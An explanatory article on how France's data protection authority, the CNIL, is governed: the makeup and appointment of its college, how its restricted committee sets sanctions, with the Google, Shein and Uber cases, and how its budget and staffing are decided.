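# The CNIL's governance: its commissioners, sanctions committee, budget and staff for AI work

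## An independent authority run by eighteen commissioners

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. Parliament created it with the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978, the *loi Informatique et Libertés*, so that computing would serve citizens without harming their privacy or freedoms. The CNIL informs people of their rights, advises organisations, gives the government opinions on draft laws, and inspects those who handle personal data. A 2004 law widened its investigative powers and allowed it to impose fines. Since May 2018 it has enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's common rules on personal data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied in stages since February 2025 and gives the CNIL new supervisory roles. In 2025 the CNIL received 20,150 complaints, carried out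 323 inspections, and issued 83 sanctions that included about €487 million in fines (*Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026).

Eighteen commissioners head the institution and together form its college. Only the president has to work at it full time.

### What independence consists of

In French law the CNIL is an independent administrative authority, a state body that takes no instructions from ministers but is funded from the state budget. According to Clusif's *Qu’est-ce que la CNIL* (2019), a short guide from an association of information-security professionals, the CNIL was the first body to have this status.

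Several rules give the word its content. Article 52 of the GDPR bars the members of any data protection authority from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. The 1978 act puts a matching duty on everyone else: ministers, public authorities and company directors may not oppose the CNIL's action and must take useful steps to make its task easier. (The text of the act, with notes, is in AFCDP's *La Loi Informatique et Libertés et la législation française*, a compilation by the French association of data protection officers.)

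Commissioners also serve fixed terms, and a government cannot remove them early because it dislikes their opinions. Under Article 53 of the GDPR, a state may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or when the member no longer meets the conditions for the post. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled against Hungary in 2014 for ending its data protection supervisor's term early, and that judgment came up again in Paris in 2025.

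The president may not hold any direct or indirect stake in a telecommunications or computing business. A general statute of January 2017 covers all independent authorities. The Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, adopted a version that bans anyone from sitting on several of them at once, except where the law gives one authority a seat on another. A commissioner who holds an incompatible post has a set time to choose between the posts. Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi portant statut général des autorités administratives indépendantes* (2017), the authority's president declares anyone who fails to choose to have resigned, and a third of the members can do the same if the president fails to choose.

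Philippe Latombe, a CNIL commissioner, also chairs a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. When the committee heard the CNIL's president in April 2026, he voluntarily gave up the chair for that hearing because of his role at the CNIL (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026).

The CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025) describes the agency's staff as contract employees of the state whom the president is free to recruit, so no ministry posts its own officials there.

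### The eighteen seats

The act divides the seats among institutions that have little in common, and most of those institutions pick their own people.

| Seats | Who fills them | Commissioners in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 parliamentarians | The Assemblée nationale (two deputies) and the Sénat (two senators) | Philippe Latombe, Julie Ozenne; Christophe Chaillou, Catherine Morin-Desailly |
| 2 from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court | Its general assembly, by election | Bertrand du Marais, Laurence Franceschini |
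| 2 from the Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court | Its general assembly, by election | Sophie Lambremon, Vincent Lesclous |
| 2 from the Cour des comptes, the national audit court | Its general assembly, by election | Philippe-Pierre Cabourdin, Isabelle Latournarie-Willems |
| 2 from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly of employers, unions and associations | The council, by election | Didier Kling, Aminata Niakaté |
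| 5 qualified figures | The government (three, by decree) and the speaker of each house of Parliament (one each) | Claude Castelluccia, Anne Debet, Marie-Laure Denis, Fabien Tarissan, Marie Zins |
| 1 chair of the commission on access to administrative documents (CADA), which handles disputes over requests to see official papers | Comes with the office | Bruno Lasserre |

Parliament, the three courts and the CESE therefore send twelve of the eighteen commissioners. The government directly names three. France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, or a representative may also attend and speak, but cannot vote.

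Commissioners serve five-year terms, renewable once, except parliamentarians, who stay for as long as their electoral mandate. Half the college, excluding the president, comes up for renewal every two and a half years. Clusif dates this cycle from February 2019. A new government therefore inherits most of the college and has to wait to influence even its own three seats.

Under the parity rules, any institution that sends two members must send one woman and one man. The government's three members must include at least one woman and one man. The two speakers' choices must also be a woman and a man, and for these two seats a member's successor is normally of the opposite sex. The college of May 2026 has nine women and nine men.

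### How the president takes office

Until 2017 the commissioners elected their own president. A law of January that year gave the choice to the head of state, who appoints one of the eighteen by decree under the procedure in Article 13 of the French Constitution. The head of state announces a candidate, and the law committee of each house then holds a public hearing and votes. The appointment fails if the votes against, added across the two committees, reach three fifths of all votes cast. Otherwise the head of state signs the decree and a five-year term begins.

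Parliament's hearings are the only outside check on the choice of president, and blocking a candidate takes a three-fifths vote against. A candidate can therefore lose the vote in one committee, or win fewer than half the votes overall, and still take office. The choice matters more than one seat in eighteen would suggest, because the president sets the plenary agenda, directs the staff, breaks tied votes and decides whether to open sanction proceedings.

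Marie-Laure Denis, a member of the Conseil d'État, has been president since February 2019. She went through the appointment procedure again in January 2024 and was reappointed that winter. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (2024) contains her written answers to twelve questions from deputies, including questions about her record, her priorities, the CNIL's role under the coming AI Act, and whether the institution had enough expertise. She signed the foreword to the annual report of May 2026 as president. Her second term runs to February 2029, and the law does not allow a third.

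Du Marais and Franceschini hold the two seats that the Conseil d'État fills, so Denis sits as one of the five qualified figures, leaving four of those seats for specialists from elsewhere. Seven of the eighteen commissioners thus come from the high courts, not counting Lasserre.

### A plenary session

The college meets in plenary once a week. The president draws up the agenda, and the CNIL publishes it. Under an older version of the rules of procedure, which the law firm Lexing reproduces, three commissioners together can ask ten working days ahead for an item to be added, and a president who refuses must inform the college.

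The college spends much of its time on draft laws and decrees on which the government wants, or must obtain, an opinion. A rapporteur presents a report and a draft decision. The president then opens a general discussion and can at any point invite the secretary-general, who runs the departments, or the staff member in charge of the file to speak. The commissioners vote, and the president's vote settles a tie. In 2025 the college adopted 133 decisions, 90 of them opinions on draft texts. It also considers guidelines and recommendations, which explain how organisations can comply with the law without binding them to one method.

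The college meets weekly and would be overwhelmed by individual complaints, so the act lets it delegate them to the president or to the vice-president who stands in for her. It may also delegate to them decisions on inspections and on whether to report crimes to the public prosecutor. The restricted committee, made up of six commissioners, decides on sanctions separately from the plenary and is never chaired by the CNIL's president.

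Denis told the deputies in 2024 that the plenary was giving about a hundred opinions a year (102 in 2023) and that the number should fall slightly, because many concerned decrees with little at stake. She added that most concerned the public sector, although private companies' use of data also raised serious questions, and that giving fewer opinions would leave more time for guidelines covering a whole sector. She also complained that some important bills never reached the CNIL. For example, nobody had consulted it on a provision in the justice law of November 2023 about remotely activating electronic devices in criminal investigations.

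The prime minister appoints a government commissioner, currently Damien Milic, who answers to the government. He attends every plenary and receives every opinion and decision, so the government learns the CNIL's views early. Despite the title, he is not one of the eighteen commissioners and has no vote. His main power is to make the college deliberate a second time, within ten days of the first decision, though the same members can reach the same decision again. He cannot use this power against corrective measures or sanctions. He may attend the restricted committee's hearings but must leave before it deliberates.

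Between sessions, the commissioners divide the subjects among themselves, and all but Denis and Lasserre follow at least one. Franceschini's subjects include political life, and in April 2025 she testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into elections, with three members of staff beside her, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2025) shows. Claude Castelluccia, a research director at the Grenoble centre of Inria, the national institute for computer science, covers artificial intelligence. Tarissan, of the public research body CNRS, covers cybersecurity and new technologies.

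Castelluccia is the college's specialist on AI as a technique, but its uses also fall within his colleagues' portfolios. Software that sorts job applications also concerns Niakaté, who follows employment, and a police system concerns Lambremon and Chaillou, who share interior ministry matters.

### Should business have seats?

In March 2025, while the Assemblée was examining a bill to simplify economic life, the deputies Terlier and Bothorel (2025) proposed in *Amendement n° CS225* that all five of the college's qualified figures come from private companies. They argued that the existing college could not properly consider the concerns of the companies it regulates, particularly about innovation. They added that more than two thirds of the seats would still represent academia and public authorities. They cited the board of the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, where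 a committee with a duty to balance skills selects several members from business. The committee examining the bill adopted the amendment.

Thirteen of the eighteen seats would indeed have stayed as they were, but hardly any academics sit in them. *Amendement n° 1092 (Rect)*, which proposes two company seats as a fallback, notes that researchers can in principle enter the college only as qualified figures. With five company seats, the CNIL would have lost Castelluccia and Tarissan, along with its health researcher and its professor of data protection law, while its work on AI was growing. Terlier and Bothorel (2025) themselves reduced the number to three in *Amendement n° 423*.

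In *Amendement n° 386*, Latombe (2025) proposed deleting the clause, although the clause's sponsors had named him among those in favour of giving economic interests a voice in the college. He listed what the academics contributed and argued that the two CESE members already represented business. That fairly describes the present pair, an auditor and a lawyer, but the CESE also includes trade unions and associations, and neither seat is reserved for an employer.

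The government proposed deleting the clause in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 2339* (2025), dated 4 April 2025, and deputies adopted the amendment. Ministers said they shared the aim of having business concerns heard, but they objected to a quota that would limit the choices of those who make appointments and narrow the range of expertise. They also thought it would be unlawful to disturb terms already under way, citing the 2014 judgment against Hungary.

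The clause changing the college was not restored, so the college kept its composition. The Assemblée nationale's final text of 14 April 2026 marks the clause as "supprimé" (deleted). On 21 May the Constitutional Council struck 25 articles from the law, according to Guimbretiere (2026), in *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique*, a statement for the CFDT trade union, but the Council cannot restore a provision that Parliament has dropped. The remaining text became law no. 2026-403 of 26 May, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospitals.

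The complaint still has some merit. Denis told the deputies in 2024 that the qualified figures should have computing skills and represent both citizens and those who process data, "notably" in the private sector. By Latombe's account, none of the five came from a company in 2025. But the existing law already lets the government and the two speakers name an engineer from industry at the next vacancy, so if business is missing from those seats, it is because they chose other people.

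### Should commissioners have to prove their competence?

In January 2018, during the debate on adapting French law to the GDPR, another group of deputies, Obono, Autain and colleagues (2018), proposed in *Amendement n° CL26* that all members be chosen for their actual competence, especially in digital technology and fundamental rights. A decree would have set the criteria, with marks from 1 to 10, and each appointing authority would have published its assessment of its candidate. Candidates would then have appeared before a jury of parliamentarians, outside experts, members of campaign groups and citizens drawn by lot. The jury would have published an advisory opinion. The deputies argued that the CNIL's work was growing and becoming more specialised, and that open selection would help to expose conflicts of interest.

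The amendment lapsed. That April, Forteza (2018), the bill's rapporteur, secured a much smaller change with *Amendement n° CL52*. The five qualified figures must now know both digital technology and civil liberties, whereas some of them previously needed to know only one of the two. The other thirteen commissioners face no such test. The judges need a minimum rank in their court, and the parliamentarians need only hold a seat and be chosen by their house.

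The objection is right about the law. The proposed remedy was weaker than it looks, because each authority would have scored its own candidate, and a court's general assembly, which chooses by election, would probably struggle to agree on a score out of ten. Of the remedy's two parts, the published hearing would have been more useful.

The case for the present college depends as much on who appoints the commissioners as on who they are. No minister can appoint a majority of them, and staggered terms make a rapid takeover harder still. Denis defends the mix of members as a source of varied expertise, and it suits much of the work, since opinions on draft decrees need people who know how the state writes law, and sanctions need people who have judged cases. The college has less technical knowledge of AI, which comes mainly from two computer scientists among the eighteen commissioners, and it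 has to rely on its staff for the rest.

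## How the restricted committee decides on sanctions

The CNIL both prosecutes and judges, so the 1978 act has to separate the two jobs within its college of eighteen. Anyone who decides to prosecute has already concluded that the accused probably broke the rules, and would judge the case with their mind partly made up. Criminal justice avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to prosecutors and judges.

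The president opens the case. A rapporteur, a commissioner from outside the restricted committee, investigates and proposes a sanction. The committee hears the rapporteur and the accused organisation, then decides in their absence.

French constitutional law allows an independent authority such as the CNIL to impose penalties as far as its task requires, provided that the law protects the rights of those it accuses. The Constitutional Council repeated this condition in *Décision n° 2025-1154 QPC du 8 août 2025* (2025).

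### The six members

The college elects the six members of the restricted committee, a chair and five others, from among its own members. Some official descriptions say the committee has five members. In April 2025, for example, the CNIL's opening statement at the parliamentary inquiry into elections described a committee of five, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

Philippe-Pierre Cabourdin, of the Cour des comptes, chaired the restricted committee when the CNIL published its annual report in May 2026. Vincent Lesclous, a retired advocate general at the Cour de cassation, was vice-chair. The other four members were Laurence Franceschini, Bertrand du Marais, Isabelle Latournarie-Willems and Didier Kling. Kling is an auditor, and the other five come from the high courts.

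The committee's members are used to weighing evidence and drafting decisions that survive an appeal. But neither of the college's two computer scientists sits on the committee, so it must rely on others for technical knowledge in a case about an algorithm. The act lets it hear anyone who may have useful information, including the CNIL's own staff.

### From complaint to fine

The Google case of 2025 began on 24 August 2022, when None Of Your Business (NOYB), a privacy campaign group, complained to the CNIL about advertisements in Gmail. Inspectors then examined Gmail and the steps for creating a Google account. CNIL inspectors can visit premises, summon people to a hearing, send a questionnaire or check a service online, sometimes under an assumed identity. In 2025 they carried out 165 inspections on site and 126 online.

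After an inspection, the president can close the file, issue a formal notice ordering the organisation to comply by a set date, or refer the case to the restricted committee (CNIL, 2026). Most breaches that lead to a formal measure never reach the committee. In 2025, the president issued 143 formal notices and 31 reminders of legal obligations, compared with 83 sanctions.

If the CNIL's president refers a case to the restricted committee, she also picks the rapporteur. The organisation receives the rapporteur's report, can reply in writing and can bring a lawyer. At the hearing, the rapporteur speaks first, followed by the organisation, any CNIL staff whose explanations are needed, and the government commissioner. The organisation has the last word before the committee's chair closes the debate.

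The committee can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the organisation to change its practices, with a further payment if it fails to comply. The committee decides whether to publish the sanction, and can require the organisation to write to each person affected at its own expense.

In Google's case, the committee found that advertisements made to look like emails needed users' consent. It also found that Google did not clearly tell people creating an account that they could use its services only if they accepted advertising trackers. On 1 September 2025, three years after the complaint, the committee imposed two fines totalling €325 million. It took into account that the CNIL had already sanctioned Google twice for similar conduct.

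On the same day, the committee fined the Irish subsidiary of the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. An inspection in August 2023 had found that Shein's website placed trackers without consent, ignored users' choices and informed them poorly. The committee based the amount partly on the scale of the tracking.

These two cases account for almost 98% of the €486,839,500 in fines that the CNIL imposed in 2025. In 2024 it issued slightly more sanctions, 87, but the fines came to only €55,212,400. Because two decisions can multiply the annual total almost ninefold, it is a poor measure of how active the committee is. The 2026 fines include €27 million for a mobile phone operator in January (CNIL, 2026) and €7 million for two companies in the retail group Fnac Darty in October (CNIL, *Sanctions*).

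### Why the Uber case went to the Dutch

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, far more than all the CNIL's 2025 fines combined. The case began with a complaint to the CNIL, but the restricted committee did not judge it.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. As the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts, the complaint concerned the information drivers received, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads a cross-border case. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led this one. It fined the company €10 million in December 2023 over the information and €290 million in July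 2024 over the transfers, and then turned to the disconnections.

The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software, with no human involved, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions when they seriously affect people, and a blocked driver loses income at once. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since ended the breaches.

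The Dutch regulator set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That year came well after the breaches, so a company that grows during a long investigation can end up paying more.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people the system affected. The dispute over whether Uber automated permanent removals matters more, because those were the most serious decisions in the case.

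Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines on the company also remain unresolved.

The CNIL worked with the Dutch authority during the checks and the analysis of the evidence, then examined the draft decision. If national authorities cannot agree on such a draft, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the matter with a binding decision. French commissioners did not set the fine, and any appeal goes through the Dutch courts rather than the Conseil d'État.

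The restricted committee could fine Google and Shein even though they also have their European bases outside France. The rules on cookies and other trackers come from a separate EU directive, to which the one-stop shop does not apply. In cross-border cases under the GDPR, the CNIL normally takes the lead only when a company has its main European base in France. It led the case against American Express Carte France, which the committee sanctioned partly for collecting too much data by recording every customer service call. The CNIL adopted four of its sixteen ordinary sanctions of 2025 together with other European authorities, and it examined nine draft sanctions from abroad.

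### One commissioner for simple cases

The restricted committee's six commissioners cannot hear every case of a weak password or an ignored request. Since 2022, the president has been able to send cases that raise no particular legal difficulty through a simplified procedure, in which one person decides.

| | Ordinary procedure | Simplified procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The restricted committee | Its chair, or a member whom the chair designates |
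| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €20,000 |
| Naming the organisation | The committee may do so | The CNIL may not |
| Sanctions in 2025 | 16 | 67 |

Four in five sanctions now follow the simplified procedure, but they involve little money. Even if all 67 had reached the €20,000 cap, they would have totaled €1.34 million.

According to the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), the most common grounds for sanctions in 2025 were poor security, failure to answer the CNIL, and failure to respect people's requests to see or erase their data or their objections to its use, with 14 cases each. Ten more cases concerned commercial or political canvassing. Those sanctioned included five candidates in the 2024 elections.

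On 17 November 2026 the CNIL announced 38 further simplified sanctions, imposed between June and October, 23 of which had begun with complaints. The breaches were again everyday ones, involving cookies, security, marketing and refusal to cooperate. Eight days earlier the CNIL's *Cybersécurité des collectivités territoriales* had reported ten simplified sanctions, imposed that month on local authorities and one public body. The CNIL had made local authorities' cybersecurity an inspection priority in 2025, and its inspectors had found obsolete operating systems and badly managed passwords.

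The procedure is a sensible use of six part-time judges, but it makes sanctions less transparent. The ban on naming firms spares a small firm publicity that could hurt it more than the fine. It also prevents outsiders from comparing cases and checking whether one commissioner is harsher than another. The CNIL made public only ten of its 83 sanctions in 2025.

### Appeals and the right to silence

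Organisations sanctioned by the restricted committee can appeal to the Conseil d'État. Cosmospace, a company that sells remote clairvoyance readings, did so after the committee fined it €250,000 on 26 September 2024. In March 2025, the company also argued that Article 22 of the 1978 act was unconstitutional because it did not require anyone to tell the accused that they could stay silent (Conseil d'État, *n° 499596*, 2025). The Conseil d'État referred the question to the Constitutional Council in June.

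The Conseil constitutionnel ruled in favour of Cosmospace on 8 August. It held that nobody has to accuse themselves, and that this applies to any sanction meant as a punishment, not only to criminal trials. A company replying to the rapporteur may admit a breach, and may think it has to answer because it was invited to reply. The law therefore had to provide for a warning that the company could remain silent.

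The unconstitutional words were the ones that let the accused submit a defence, so striking them out at once would have left defendants worse off. The Council postponed the repeal to 1 October 2026 to give Parliament time to rewrite the article, and required the CNIL to give the warning in the meantime. It also ruled that nobody could use the flaw to challenge earlier sanctions, so Cosmospace, whose case had changed the procedure, had to contest its own fine on other grounds.

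The Council soon applied the same right to the financial markets regulator and the airport nuisance authority, as the law review *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* notes. But in the same Cosmospace case, the Conseil d'État held that the right to silence does not cover the CNIL's investigations. A company may stay silent before the restricted committee, but it risks a fine for failing to cooperate if it ignores the inspectors' questions.

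In another ruling, on 25 June 2026, in a case brought by the telecoms company Orange, the Council struck down provisions under which three authorities, including the CNIL, enforced the same ban on unsolicited marketing, according to *The constitutional censure of the cumulative enforcement regime of Article L. 34-5*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The Conseil d'État issued 80 rulings on CNIL decisions in 2025 and upheld the CNIL's position in 97.5% of them. This is limited evidence of the quality of its sanctions, because only 11 of the 89 new appeals that year concerned sanctions. Another 53 came from people who wanted the CNIL to reopen a complaint.

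### How far the separation goes

The bill that became the general statute of January 2017 barred members of a sanctions committee from taking part when their authority's college decides to prosecute. The government named the CNIL among the bodies concerned in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL29* (2016), which deputies adopted in committee. The rule has little effect at the CNIL, because the president opens proceedings without a vote by the college. The 1978 act also bars the committee's members from taking part in inspections.

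Members of the restricted committee also sit in the CNIL's weekly plenary, where they help to write its guidance. When the committee sanctioned organisations over cookies in 2025, it held against them that they must have known the rules, since the CNIL had publicised them for years. Commissioners who had voted for a recommendation could therefore later treat it as a warning that the accused had ignored.

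Still, the overlap seems tolerable. Guidance is general, so approving a text on cookies does not mean a commissioner has formed a view of what Shein did. The committee must find a breach of the law, not just the guidance, and the Conseil d'État can overrule its interpretation. The chair must also prevent conflicts between members' other positions and their role as judges.

The staff's roles are less separate than the commissioners'. Inspectors and sanctions lawyers work in one department, whose director, Victor Nicolle, calls the link between them essential. This arrangement is defensible as long as they all work on the prosecution's side, but it makes the independence of the restricted committee's six commissioners more important, because they are the first people to review a file who did not help build it.

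The president's power to choose cases is harder to check. A company she prosecutes gets a report, a hearing, six judges and an appeal. When she closes a file instead, the restricted committee never sees it. A complainant can challenge the closure before the Conseil d'État, as the 53 appeals show. But if a case began with an inspection rather than a complaint, perhaps nobody outside the CNIL knows enough to object.

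## Who sets the budget and how the staff has grown

The CNIL's president chooses which cases to pursue, but the government largely decides how many staff she may employ to build them. The CNIL is funded from the state budget through programme 308, a budget line under the prime minister. The *Projet annuel de performances*, an annex to the 2026 finance bill, lists ten independent bodies in this programme, including the Défenseur des droits, the broadcasting and online regulator Arcom, and the CADA, whose chair sits in the CNIL's college.

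The CNIL receives about a fifth of the programme's funding. A Sénat summary of the 2025 bill put the programme's payments at €141.5 million, and the CNIL ended up with about €30.2 million. The bill gave €31.5 million to the Défenseur des droits and €12.5 million to the HATVP, which checks politicians' declarations of interests.

### From request to vote

Each year the CNIL asks for money and posts for the following year. It negotiates with the prime minister's services and the budget ministry, and the prime minister settles any disagreements. The government then tells the CNIL the figures and writes them into the finance bill, which it presents in the autumn.

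Parliament votes on the result but has limited room to change it. It approves money by "mission", a group of programmes. Members may move credits between programmes in a mission but may not raise the total, so a deputy who wants more for the CNIL has to take it from another programme in the mission. Programme 308 shares its mission with programme 129, which pays for the prime minister's services.

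Amendment no. 760 to the 2026 bill at the Assemblée nationale sought at least 40 more posts for the CNIL and proposed taking €2 million from the Legion of Honour to pay for them. The CNIL spent about €83,000 on pay per post in 2025, so €2 million would have covered 40 people for about seven months, or 24 for a full year.

The CNIL's budget can still change after the vote. The finance ministry holds back part of the credits as a reserve against unforeseen needs, and the government can cancel credits by decree during the year. The €30.2 million is what the CNIL had after these reserves. At the very end of 2025, the manager of programme 308 allowed it to commit another €157,662, of which it could pay out €120,000 that year.

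The CNIL has more freedom in spending its allocation than a ministry department does. It does not need the finance ministry's controllers to approve its spending in advance, and the Cour des comptes audits its accounts afterwards.

### What €30.2 million pays for

Pay takes up €26 million of the budget. The CNIL counts more than 87% of the remaining €4.2 million as costs it cannot reduce, such as daily running costs, training and staff welfare. That leaves about €500,000 a year for new projects.

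The CNIL has looked for outside money to fill the gap. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, is contributing €348,000 over 2024–2026 to make the CNIL's information systems accessible to disabled users. The European Commission gave €172,000 for FantomApp, a mobile app that helps teenagers control what others can see about them online. The CNIL must carry out these projects and may not spend the grants on anything else. The grants are also temporary, so they cannot support permanent posts.

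The CNIL spent €25.3 million of its pay budget in 2025, leaving almost €700,000 unused, more than its whole margin for new projects. A budget official could use this against the CNIL. The CNIL attributes its vacancies to slow recruitment and normal turnover, and it used some of the money they freed to extend temporary contracts. The 3% underspend is small for an employer competing for specialists, but it means that new posts would not be filled immediately.

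### Where the fines go

The Treasury collects the fines the CNIL imposes, and the money goes to the general state budget, not to the CNIL. In 2025 the CNIL imposed €486.8 million in fines, sixteen times its own budget, although a successful appeal can reduce what the state receives.

Fines would be an unreliable source of funding for the CNIL. Without the Google and Shein cases, the year's fines would have been under €12 million, well below what the institution costs. If the CNIL relied on a share of its fines, it could not plan its recruitment, and the companies it fined would argue that it had a financial motive.

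Other countries have accepted part of that risk or found another source of funding. Under Italy's data protection code, the Italian authority receives half of each year's fines to spend on inspections and public information. In Britain, organisations that handle personal data pay an annual fee, which funds most of the regulator's data protection work. British ministers set the rates, so the government still has a role in the process. The British regulator also handles disputes over access to official documents, which the CADA handles in France, so its total budget and staff are not directly comparable with the CNIL's.

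### Three ways of counting staff

French budget documents use three measures of staffing that people often confuse. The cap on posts is the most staff a body may employ, averaged over the year. The *schéma d'emplois* is the number of posts the body gains or loses between January and December. Full-time equivalents worked (ETPT) measure the staff time it used. Someone who works 80% of full time for three months counts as 0.2 ETPT.

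The timing of recruitment can make these figures differ. A person who starts a new post on 1 October adds one to that year's new posts but only a quarter to its ETPT. The other three quarters are added the following year, even if nobody creates another post. This probably explains why the 2026 bill raised the combined cap for the authorities in programme 308 by five, to 755 ETPT, although the Sénat's law committee found no new posts for them.

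The CNIL publishes the following series for its own staff.

| Year | ETPT | Gain over previous year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 198 | – | – |
| 2018 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2019 | 215 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 2020 | 225 | 10 | 4.7% |
| 2021 | 245 | 20 | 8.9% |
| 2022 | 270 | 25 | 10.2% |
| 2023 | 288 | 18 | 6.7% |
| 2024 | 298 | 10 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 303 | 5 | 1.7% |

The CNIL gained 105 posts in eight years, an increase of 53%. Most of the growth came after the GDPR took effect in 2018, including 63 posts from 2021 to 2023. The yearly gain peaked at 25 in 2022 and has shrunk every year since.

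The CNIL labels the 303 figure as ETPT (full-time equivalents worked) but also reports using 97% of its cap on posts. The figure could therefore be the cap, with about 294 full-time equivalents at work, or the work actually done, under a cap of about 312. The 294 estimate seems more likely because the round steps in the series look more like authorised posts than measured working time.

Of the CNIL's staff in 2025, 59%, or roughly 180 people, had joined since 2020. The CNIL grew by only 88 posts over the same period, so about half of these recruits replaced people who had left.

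### Ten posts, then eight, then six

A provisional five-year budget plan gave the CNIL ten new posts for 2025. The government's first notification reduced this to eight, and the CNIL finally obtained six, none of them for the department responsible for artificial intelligence. Two went to the department that handles complaints and one to inspections and sanctions. Another two went to the general secretariat, for work on the national filter against online scams, accessibility and communication. The last went to public information.

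The CNIL obtained no new posts for 2026. It was not singled out, since the Sénat's finance committee recorded no new posts for the whole of programme 308, the budget programme for the protection of rights. In the other half of the same budget mission, the prime minister's strategy commission, the civil service institute and the government information service lost a total of 25 posts, while the secretariat for defence and national security gained 18. The government was still willing to create posts, but it gave security priority over the protection of rights.

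### The case for restraint

The government's argument starts from the public finances. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2027* contains forecasts of a public deficit of 5.4% of GDP in 2026 and 5.0% in 2027, with debt rising to 121.7% of GDP. The 2023 plan had aimed for a deficit of 2.7% by 2027. The government also estimated, in its *Plafonds de dépenses en vue de l’examen et du vote du PLF* (2026), that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost about €3 billion in the first year, a hundred times the CNIL's budget, and €11 billion by the third.

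Parliament's budget specialists disagree about what this should mean for independent authorities. Marie-Christine Dalloz, who follows the mission for the Assemblée nationale's finance committee, wants tighter limits. In her October 2025 report, she called the continued strengthening of most of these authorities inconsistent with the savings asked of other public bodies. In an amendment to the 2026 bill, she put the increase in the CNIL's cap at 55%, close to the growth in the table. She wanted a fixed maximum for each authority's staff and proposed cancelling the €3 million increase planned for programme 308. The centre-right Horizons group also proposed holding the programme at its 2025 level, in its own amendment.

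The rapporteur of the Sénat's law committee, by contrast, warned that budget restraint was preventing the programme's bodies from fully carrying out their essential work. The HATVP could not hire the experts it needed to detect foreign interference, and the Défenseur des droits had asked for 14 posts and received none.

Dalloz is right that the CNIL grew quickly while other administrations were cutting back, and a small body can use its size to excuse almost any increase. But a permanent cap makes sense only if the CNIL's work is also fixed, and Parliament and the EU keep adding to it. A cap would also save very little, since the CNIL's budget was less than five euros of every €100,000 that central government spent in 2025. The better argument for restraint is fairness, because a freeze has little effect if every small body gets an exception.

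According to a National Rally amendment that the Assemblée nationale rejected, the cost of independent authorities rose from €328 million in 2022 to €810 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is about two and a half times the 2022 figure, though the rise was described in the amendment as almost a tripling. The CNIL can explain very little of this increase, because its staff grew by only 12% between 2022 and 2025.

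### The 2027 bill

The government announced its spending plans for 2027 well before it presented the bill. Journal du Net's *Le gouvernement limite la hausse des dépenses des ministères à 0,4%* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government limited spending increases to 0.4% for most ministries, with an exception for the armed forces. 24matins' *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that by mid-September the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, wanted to hold all state spending outside defence at its 2026 level. Because prices are rising, either limit means a cut in real terms.

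Ministers adopted the bill on 1 October. La Lettre's *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that funding for independent authorities was flat overall. The commissions that check campaign accounts and intelligence surveillance received double-digit increases, while the national human rights commission and the bioethics committee lost a large share of their funding. A small authority can therefore still get more money when the total is flat, but more posts for the CNIL would normally mean less for another authority.

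The Sénat is unlikely to provide extra money. Its general budget rapporteur, Christine Lavarde, complained that the government was relying too much on taxes and too little on savings, according to *« Une récession n’est pas à exclure »* (Jacquot, 2026). On 30 November, the senators adopted the first part of the bill, which mainly concerns revenue, but still missed the deficit target, according to Journal du Net's *Les sénateurs n'arrivent pas à atteindre l'objectif d'économies budgétaires* (2026). The credits for programme 308 are in the second part.

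If Parliament does not pass a budget by the end of December, a stopgap special law will let the state collect taxes and keep existing services running. *« Des difficultés certaines », voire des « risques majeurs »* (Jacquot, 2026) describes a finance inspectorate report on what would happen if the special law stayed in place for much of 2027. The inspectors expected the deficit to widen by 0.5% of GDP. For the CNIL, the more immediate effect would be a delay in creating posts, since the law is designed to continue the previous year's services. The 2026 budget was also late, becoming law on 19 February 2026.

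### A paymaster under supervision

The government decides how many people the CNIL has to inspect ministries and, if necessary, reprimand them in public. The law forbids ministers from giving the CNIL instructions, but a ministry could still escape inspection because the CNIL has too few inspectors.

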